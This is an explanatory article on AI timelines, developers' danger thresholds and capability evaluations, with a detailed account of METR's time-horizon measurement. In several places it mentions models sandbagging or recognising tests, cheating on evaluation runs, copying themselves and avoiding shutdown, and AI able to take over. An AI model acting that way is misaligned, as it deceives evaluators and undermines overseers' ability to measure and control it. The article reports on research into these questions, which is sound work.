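# Short studies of how soon AI could become a threat, and ways to bound what current models can do

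## What is being timed and what is being bounded

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. A capability evaluation tests what an existing system can do. Researchers, companies and governments use both to judge how long they have to prepare for AI systems that could do harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Most of the systems studied are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code. Many now work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the model runs software, looks things up and carries on for hours with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models.

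Well-informed people disagree by decades about when such systems will become dangerous. Developers have partly avoided the dispute with "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take a step such as tightening its security or pausing training if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that this approach is compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, since a company doesn't have to act until a model reaches that level. But the approach depends entirely on measuring ability accurately, and the funder worries that current evaluations are too immature to do so.

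### The thresholds developers use

The word "threat" has a fairly specific meaning in developers' documents. Each company names a few fields in which a model could do grave damage and sets a threshold for each, the level of capability at which it will treat a model as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this damage as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels in each. A model at "High" significantly worsens an existing danger, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

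For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar first threshold, for helping people with something like an undergraduate science degree. The two companies' higher thresholds mostly concern weapons that do not yet exist. A model reaches OpenAI's if it can help an expert develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human involved. A model reaches Anthropic's if it can substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

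Most of these are statements about uplift, the change in what a person achieves when given an AI system, so they need a point of comparison. OpenAI compares its novice with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its upper threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under either comparison, a new model can cross the threshold even if a rival's product already gives the same help.

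In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The much higher Critical level covers a model that develops working exploits, without human intervention, for previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, or that devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

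AI research differs from the other fields because a model that speeds it up harms nobody directly. Anthropic worries that faster AI progress would bring on all the other threats very quickly. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, summarises Anthropic's threshold as two years of progress in one, and the company now says it has crossed it. Under the more exact wording of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities in aggregate advance, or look set to advance, at double the usual rate. "Usual" here means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account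 for much of the doubling.

This progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for an effective ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would make the gain 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April so that doubled productivity alone would not meet it.

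OpenAI sets different thresholds for the same field. Its High level is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speed-up is much harder to reach than a twofold one, so a forecast that AI will soon "accelerate AI research" can be correct under only one company's threshold.

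Developers also revise their thresholds, so the date on which a model officially becomes dangerous can shift without any change in the model. Anthropic revised its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

### How an evaluation runs

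A threshold describes a capability, meaning something a model can do under conditions that somebody could arrange, whether or not it does so in everyday use. To test for a capability, evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice server or repairing faulty software. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and the chance to try again. Each attempt has a budget that caps its computing power, money or time. Evaluators then score the result, often with an automatic check that returns pass or fail, though Coefficient Giving prefers finer grades that register partial progress. They repeat the tasks because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and they may give the same tasks to skilled people to obtain a human baseline. The way they count repeated attempts can change the result considerably. A model that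 succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who can see at once which attempt worked may care only about the 65% figure.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds, computing power or further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for tests with the scaffolding and computing power that people building on the model will probably use. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which the evaluator keeps the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but these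 were simple, well-known methods that a determined user would have tried.

### Lower and upper bounds

If a model completes a task without cheating, evaluators have a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much. If it fails, the cause may be the model's own limits, a poor scaffold or a small budget. To claim an upper bound, a level that the model does not exceed, evaluators must also argue that nobody could get much more out of it, and the bound is only as good as the assumptions in that argument. Coefficient Giving asks for reliable upper bounds "within available budgets", which leaves open what somebody with a larger budget could do.

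Two statements about OpenAI's model Astra illustrate the difference between an upper and a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, meaning it had no convincing upper bound below that threshold. By September, it had gathered enough further evidence to say in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, which is a claim about a lower bound.

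Evaluators often cannot responsibly set the task that matters most. They will not ask a model to help someone release a real pathogen, so they use a safer or cheaper task as a proxy. Coefficient Giving cites Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises that measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but does not directly test whether a model can find the most valuable zero-days. The funder also treats skill at AI research as a proxy for skill at research in biology, chemistry or weapons, because it expects models to become good at AI research first. Using a proxy requires a second inference, from the substitute to the real danger, which can be wrong in either direction. A model may pass the exercise and still be unable to carry out the attack, or it may fail because of a difficulty that a real attacker could avoid.

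### Distance and rate

To a first approximation, the time left before a threshold is the distance from present ability to the threshold, divided by the rate of progress. Forecasters often measure ability by the time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). If the horizon grows exponentially, the natural unit of distance is a doubling, and the sum becomes:

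time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best current model completes tasks of one working day, that the danger begins at a working year of 250 days, and that the horizon doubles every four months. Going from 1 day to 250 takes about eight doublings, or 32 months. If the doubling time is really 5.5 months, the period becomes 44 months. If the danger begins only at three working years, it becomes 38 months. If the tests overstated the model's ability and it manages only an eighth of a day in real work, the period is again 44 months. Even an eightfold error in present ability or in the threshold shifts the date by only three doubling times, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole period in proportion.

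Both kinds of bound can be used in the same calculation. For a given threshold and rate, a lower bound on ability gives the latest date the threshold could be reached, and an upper bound gives the earliest. Suppose the model in the example has completed one-day tasks, and evaluators can argue convincingly that no amount of elicitation would get it past eight-day tasks. Then five to eight doublings remain, which puts the threshold 20 to 32 months away. Without the upper bound, the measurements can't rule out that the model has already crossed the threshold.

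Google relies on similar reasoning when it schedules its tests. It sets "alert thresholds" below the danger level to warn when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up. The example assumes a steady rate of progress. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, the eight doublings would take about 23 months instead of 32.

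Forecasters dispute all three quantities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought the milestone required, at 80% success, from three years to one. Partly as a result, his median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The starting point is also disputed. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI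 are Wrong*, data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark horizons imply, and that the gap is widening.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Because the inputs are so uncertain, a timeline should be a probability distribution over dates, and a single year is a poor summary of it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using Kokotajlo's distribution, as of spring 2026, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

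Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the earliest current forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They wrote it after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

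At the late end, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. He is forecasting yet another event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Both figures predate METR's estimate, and either man may have changed his forecast since.

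Part of the gap between 2027 and 2045 comes from the definitions, since a company could come to prefer automated researchers well before software can do every remote job. Part of it is real disagreement about the same event. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Whether that contradicts the AI Futures forecast depends on how long the wider world takes to change once AI research no longer needs people. Someone who expects a lag of a decade could accept both.

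## What makes a short study worth running

A study can narrow a disagreement about timelines only if some of its possible results are much more likely under one timeline than another. Many interesting measurements don't meet this condition. For example, a new model scoring a few points higher on an exam than last year's model wouldn't surprise someone who expects dangerous systems in 2027 or someone who expects them in 2045, so neither would learn much about the date.

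### How far a result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to a short timeline and 70% to a long one. She is considering a study of whether AI agents do nearly as well in real software projects as they do on tests. She expects a strong result 60% of the time if the timeline is short and 20% of the time if it is long. Her overall probability of a strong result is therefore:

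0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32

The short timeline contributes 0.18 of the 0.32 probability of a strong result. A strong result should therefore raise her probability of a short timeline to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or 56%. A weak result should lower it to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, or 18%.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. She starts with odds of 3 to 7 for the short timeline. A strong result is three times as likely under the short timeline, so she multiplies the odds by this "likelihood ratio" of three to get 9 to 7. A weak result is half as likely under the short timeline (40% against 80%), so it halves the odds to 3 to 14.

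Now suppose she expects the strong result 55% of the time under a short timeline and 45% under a long one. A strong result would raise her probability of a short timeline from 30% to 34%, and a weak one would lower it to 26%. She would need five or six strong results in a row to match the effect of one from the better study. That assumes the studies are independent, but studies of the same models on similar tasks tend to share flaws.

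A high likelihood ratio isn't enough, because the result may hardly ever occur. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use a measure that allows for this, the "value of information". It is the amount by which a result reduces uncertainty on average:

value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the starting probability, q is the chance of a strong result, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities after a strong and a weak result. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the forecaster is sure and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%:

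H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The forecaster starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The better study reduces this to 0.77 on average, so it is worth about 0.11 bits, roughly 18 times as much as the weaker one. (A strong result would leave her less certain than before, since 56% is closer to even odds than 30% is, but the reduction from a weak result outweighs this on average.) Another study might have a 3% chance of a spectacular finding under the short timeline and a 0.1% chance under the long one. That finding would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and raise her probability of the short timeline to 93%. But she expects it only about once in a hundred attempts, so this study is worth about a ninth as much as the one with a ratio of three.

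Finding questions that score well is the hard part. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding forecasting record) about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample was small and the forecasts were about extinction, so the figure may not apply to timelines. The project to find these questions was also long, running from May 2022 to October 2023.

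Language models don't yet offer an easy way to find early events that would inform a forecast. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked them to name an earlier event that would be informative about each. They then measured how far the market price moved when that event was settled. The three frontier models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

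Somebody also has to judge what the 60% and the 20% should be. *Research topic*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines, recommends working out before starting the research what evidence each competing model predicts. A forecaster who waits until the result is in can easily persuade herself that she expected it.

Real updates are often about the size of the one in the example. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reported that his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%, the same change that a single result with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 would produce. He raised his estimate after seeing AI systems complete very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, though he described his guesses as unstable.

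### Whether both sides accept the measure

The calculation works for two people only if they agree about the likelihoods. Suppose the forecaster has a colleague who starts at 10% but accepts her likelihoods of 60% and 20%. After a strong result, she moves to 56% and he moves to 25%, so both have moved a long way in the same direction. A third person thinks AI companies will train their models to do well in this kind of study whatever the timeline, so he expects a strong result 60% of the time in either case. It is rational for him not to change his estimate.

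It is much better to discover this before the study, while the people who disagree can still settle which tasks count, who judges success, how large a budget the model gets and what score would count as strong. If the third person objects to tasks that companies can train for, the researchers can replace them with unpublished work from real projects. Naam, for example, distrusts benchmark horizons, so he has little reason to shorten his timeline when one doubles again. He would have more reason if the tasks came from ordinary work and the people who normally judge that work approved the results.

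Opposing camps can sometimes agree on such a measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. One of the strongest shared "cruxes", or questions whose answer would change people's minds, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would become less worried if years of further progress produced no such finding. But the questions that most informed each group were generally fairly different, so a study that one camp finds decisive may not persuade the other.

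### Whether the result arrives in time

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, slightly faster than Kokotajlo assumed in April, and a team takes eight months from collecting its data to publishing. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(8 ÷ 3.6), or about 4.7. If the team measured a horizon of one hour, the best models will have a horizon of nearly five hours when the paper is published.

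To correct for the delay, readers need to know the doubling time, which they often dispute. The correction is more than sixfold if the doubling time is three months and threefold if it is five months.

Some findings stay useful longer than others. A lower bound on what models can do usually stays true, because a newer model can normally do whatever the older one did. An upper bound applies only to the model and methods that the researchers tested, and a new release can make it irrelevant. The relationship between two measurements may hold longer than either measurement does. For example, if the tasks models can handle in real work are only an eighth as long as those they complete on tests, that ratio could remain useful for several generations of models, provided it stays constant. Naam thinks it doesn't, in which case researchers would have to measure it more than once.

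The test can also go out of date by becoming saturated, meaning that models succeed so often that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) already describes METR's time-horizon measurement as saturated. Researchers planning a long study therefore need tasks that are much too hard for the models they start with.

One remedy is to publish early and accept rougher work. METR does this in its *Notes*, a series of unpolished updates separate from its main research, and published 18 of them between January and mid-November 2026. Another is to design a study that others can easily repeat whenever a company releases a new model. Neither helps much with trials that need many people, because recruiting participants and timing their work takes months.

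### The published lists of projects

Researchers have been listing such studies for more than a decade. AI Impacts published several lists in early 2015, when there were no general-purpose language models to test, so most of its proposals relied on history. Its *Possible Empirical Investigations* proposed estimating the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and working out how much of the improvement in chess programs came from faster machines. The answers matter for timelines because a forecaster who thinks hardware drives progress should watch different evidence from one who thinks software does.

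AI Impacts also roughly estimated how many hours some of its projects would take and rated their value out of ten. The highest-rated project, at nine, would have an AI researcher spend about 2,000 hours solving a problem from the 1980s with modern methods on 1980s hardware. Interviewing researchers about the relative importance of hardware and software scored seven and would take about 20 hours. The group warned readers not to take the scores very seriously, but the interviews were the obvious place to start because they would take a hundredth of the time.

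AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) added two proposals that bear more directly on how quickly AI could become dangerous. One was to take skills at which machines now surpass people and measure how long the machines took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and then beyond the best. The other was to model an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, by measuring each link in that feedback loop separately.

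AI Impacts has since published pages on how long AI takes to cross the human range. It also collected historical cases of sudden jumps in technology and, according to its *Research problems*, was still updating that collection in 2020. In a July 2026 discussion for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham covered a new paper on the feedback loop, which models whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress self-sustaining.

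The lists have also included questions that nobody could settle. Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) to improve its models of AI progress. The list contains ordinary forecasting questions, proposals for gathering data, and some questions described in its introduction as unresolvable. Unresolvable questions may help people think, but they can't provide a result that two sides have agreed to accept.

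At the start of 2025, Steve Newman tried to identify evidence that would distinguish short timelines from long ones within two years. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and described the slowest and fastest scenarios he found plausible. In the slow scenario, by 2035 AI is still useful mainly for self-contained problems with clear answers and has had no earth-shaking effect. In the fast one, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028 at the earliest, barring an unusual run of luck.

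Newman proposed watching whether progress in reasoning spread to problems without clear right answers, whether people used agents for increasingly long tasks in open settings, and whether there was at least one fundamental breakthrough a year. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. A similar post, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, suggested tracking how long companies take to train their frontier models.

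The results so far are mixed. The size of Greenblatt's software tasks fits the fast scenario, but the tasks are also easy to check, and Newman expected progress on problems like that in the slow scenario too. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Epoch AI also had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly and saw little or no improvement, which is evidence against the continuous learning that Newman thought a short timeline would probably need. Newman described most of his indicators without giving a score that would settle them, so people on both sides can still claim that events support their view.

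Newman considered the effect of AI on AI research the most important indicator, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. METR, an outside organisation, has since gained a partial view by analysing a public contest to train a small language model quickly, the rate of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's own figures on how much code its staff produce.

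The largest sums came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It invited proposals on capability evaluation, with an initial deadline of April 2025, and expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It wanted cyber benchmarks that cover an entire attack and relate scores to the abilities of particular kinds of attacker. It also wanted studies of how performance rises with spending on elicitation and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones.

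Benchmarks from the funder's earlier call, in November 2023, had already proved useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States used several of them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Epoch AI found that scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together, and that they tracked METR's time horizon closely until it saturated. This suggests that a cheap test can often replace an expensive one as a measure of general ability, though not necessarily as a measure of a specific danger.

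The funder's timescale is a weakness because models can improve a lot before a project ends. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it triples during a six-month project and grows about a hundredfold during a two-year one. When the funder issued its call, scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, had already risen from under 2% at its release to 25%.

Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues collected much smaller projects for *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, with suggestions from more than 20 experts over four months. The full document, *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, includes time estimates for most of them. The contributors estimate three to nine months for a trial of how much AI helps with AI research, in which engineers are randomly assigned either AI or only a search engine and work as fast as they can. They estimate one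 to three months for giving an agent a very hard, open-ended task and seeing how long it keeps making progress. Experiments on whether a model can recognise a test, or deliberately do badly on one ("sandbag"), would take a week to a month each.

Researchers have now tried versions of several of these. In March 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR described two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt existing computer games at his request. This resembles the open-ended task, but two runs are too few to measure anything precisely. In November, METR published a study of whether models can tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities. The returns to more computing power remain unclear, even though, according to the list, studying them would take only three months. Epoch AI reports that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so each further improvement requires multiplying the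 computing power, but it doesn't know the most effective way to use the extra computing power or whether the answer is the same in every field.

### The main types of study

The durations below follow the published estimates where there are any. The others, and the rankings of cost, are rough judgements.

| Type of study | Cost | Duration | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and conditional forecasts | Low to medium | 20 hours to well over a year | Which results would change people's minds? | Small samples of opinion |
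| Analysis of public records | Low | About 100 hours | Is progress speeding up? | AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of extra people and computing power |
| Analysis of transcripts of people working with AI | Low | Weeks | How much time could AI be saving at most? | People choose different tasks once they have AI |
| Review of AI work by the people who normally judge it | Medium | Weeks to months | Does success on tests carry over to real work? | Covers few kinds of work, and reviewers differ |
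| Time-horizon measurement | High to build, lower to repeat | Months to build | How long a task can a model finish, and how fast is that length growing? | Saturation, and tasks tidier than real work |
| Randomised trial with and without AI | High | 3 to 9 months | How much uplift do people get? | Slow, and needs many participants |
| Tests with increasing computing budgets | Medium to high | About 3 months | What could a better-funded user get from the model? | The trend may not continue past the largest budget tried |
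| Tests for sandbagging or recognition of tests | Low | 1 week to 1 month per experiment | Can researchers trust a low score? | A model that can recognise a test may not act on it |
| New benchmark for a dangerous capability | High, often $0.2 million or more | 6 months to 2 years | Can a model complete the hardest steps of an attack? | Relies on proxy tasks, and may saturate soon after release |

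## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

Most of the forecasts described so far rely in some way on METR's time horizon. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because no single test could track several years of progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, released in 2019, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. METR combined several benchmarks and rated every task by how long it takes a skilled person. That puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale, even if they come from different tests.

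According to METR's own summary of the paper, AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. Tasks that take a person longer usually have more steps, which is partly why METR chose human time as its measure. The summary also reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

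### How METR makes the measurement

METR starts by collecting tasks. The original suite had 170 from three sources. One contained 66 short software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, supplied longer tasks, and the third, RE-Bench, supplied AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score every task.

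Marcus describes one of the longer tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The model has to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without recording any transaction twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one.

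METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and it asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

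These times contain errors in both directions. The contractors are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. But leaving out failed attempts can make a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who would have taken longest may have given up.

Next, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then gives the model six independent runs at each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more. The thousand or so runs would in theory take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

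The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. It can be written as:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, which means that going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The horizon at any other success rate s follows from the same two numbers:

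h(s) = h × ((1 − s) ÷ s)^(1 ÷ β)

### An example with invented data

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, each four times as long as the one before, with these results:

| Human time | Successes in 6 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 8 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 32 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 1 | 13% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 0 | 2% |

The fitting software finds the values of h and β that make these results most probable. Here h is 32 minutes and β is about 1.4, so the 80% horizon is 32 × 0.25^(1 ÷ 1.4), or about 12 minutes.

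The same formula gives a 99% horizon of just over a minute, but the model attempted no tasks that short, so the data don't test this figure. For much the same reason, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs one of these tasks done therefore can't count on repeated attempts to succeed.

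### The series up to early 2026

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the original. The first five rows below come from that release, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by METR's Ajeya Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
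|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR gets the intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly draws a new set of tasks and runs from the ones it has, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times to see how much the answer varies.

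To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The result depends heavily on the starting year. With models from 2019 onward, the doubling time was 196 days, a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven. With models from 2023 onward it was 131 days, and with models from 2024 onward it was 89. Which figure a forecaster uses will depend on whether they think the faster progress since 2024 will last.

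METR has defended its choice of an exponential curve. In the 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. Without a slowdown, the data provide almost no information about where the ceiling would be.

The series is incomplete because METR does not test every model. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. In the same update, METR said that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the existing tasks.

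### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, leaving METR with few tasks it could use to set an upper limit. He adds that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration at the time was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

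In the invented example, the estimate becomes much less precise once a model succeeds more than half the time on every task. In the original data, one more success on the longest task would raise the horizon from 32 minutes to about 41. If a stronger model attempted the same five tasks six times each, it might succeed 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 times. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so the fitted curve has to continue past the longest task, and it crosses 50% at about 21 hours. One more success on the longest task, a change in one run out of 30, would raise the estimate about sixfold, to about 125 hours.

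METR's real suite has far more tasks, but it has the same weakness at the upper end. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with about three times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well within the middle of the range.

The scale is also less certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive because each attempt takes a contractor at least a working day, and some attempts will fail.

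The effect of errors in the human times depends on their pattern. If every time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time is unaffected. If only the times for long tasks are doubled, METR will record one extra doubling as models move from short tasks to long ones, and progress will look faster than it was. If the times for long tasks are too low, progress will look slower. Errors in the estimates for long tasks are therefore a bigger problem for the trend than a general bias from the choice of contractors.

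### Choices in the analysis

As the tasks become too easy, the results also depend more on METR's method of analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours after the correction.

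Such mistakes can affect recent models more because their horizons lie near or beyond the longest tasks in the data. Suppose a penalty made the curve for the stronger invented model about an eighth less steep. The curve would still pass close to the observed results, but it would fall to 50% at a longer task length, raising the horizon from 21 hours to 29. The same change would leave the weaker model's horizon at 32 minutes, because its successes and failures are evenly balanced around that point.

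The choice of tasks changed METR's estimates more than the March correction did. When METR moved from the original suite to TH1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

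METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this had less effect. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, o3's two estimates were 116 and 119 minutes. A change of that size is small compared with the confidence intervals.

### Cheating

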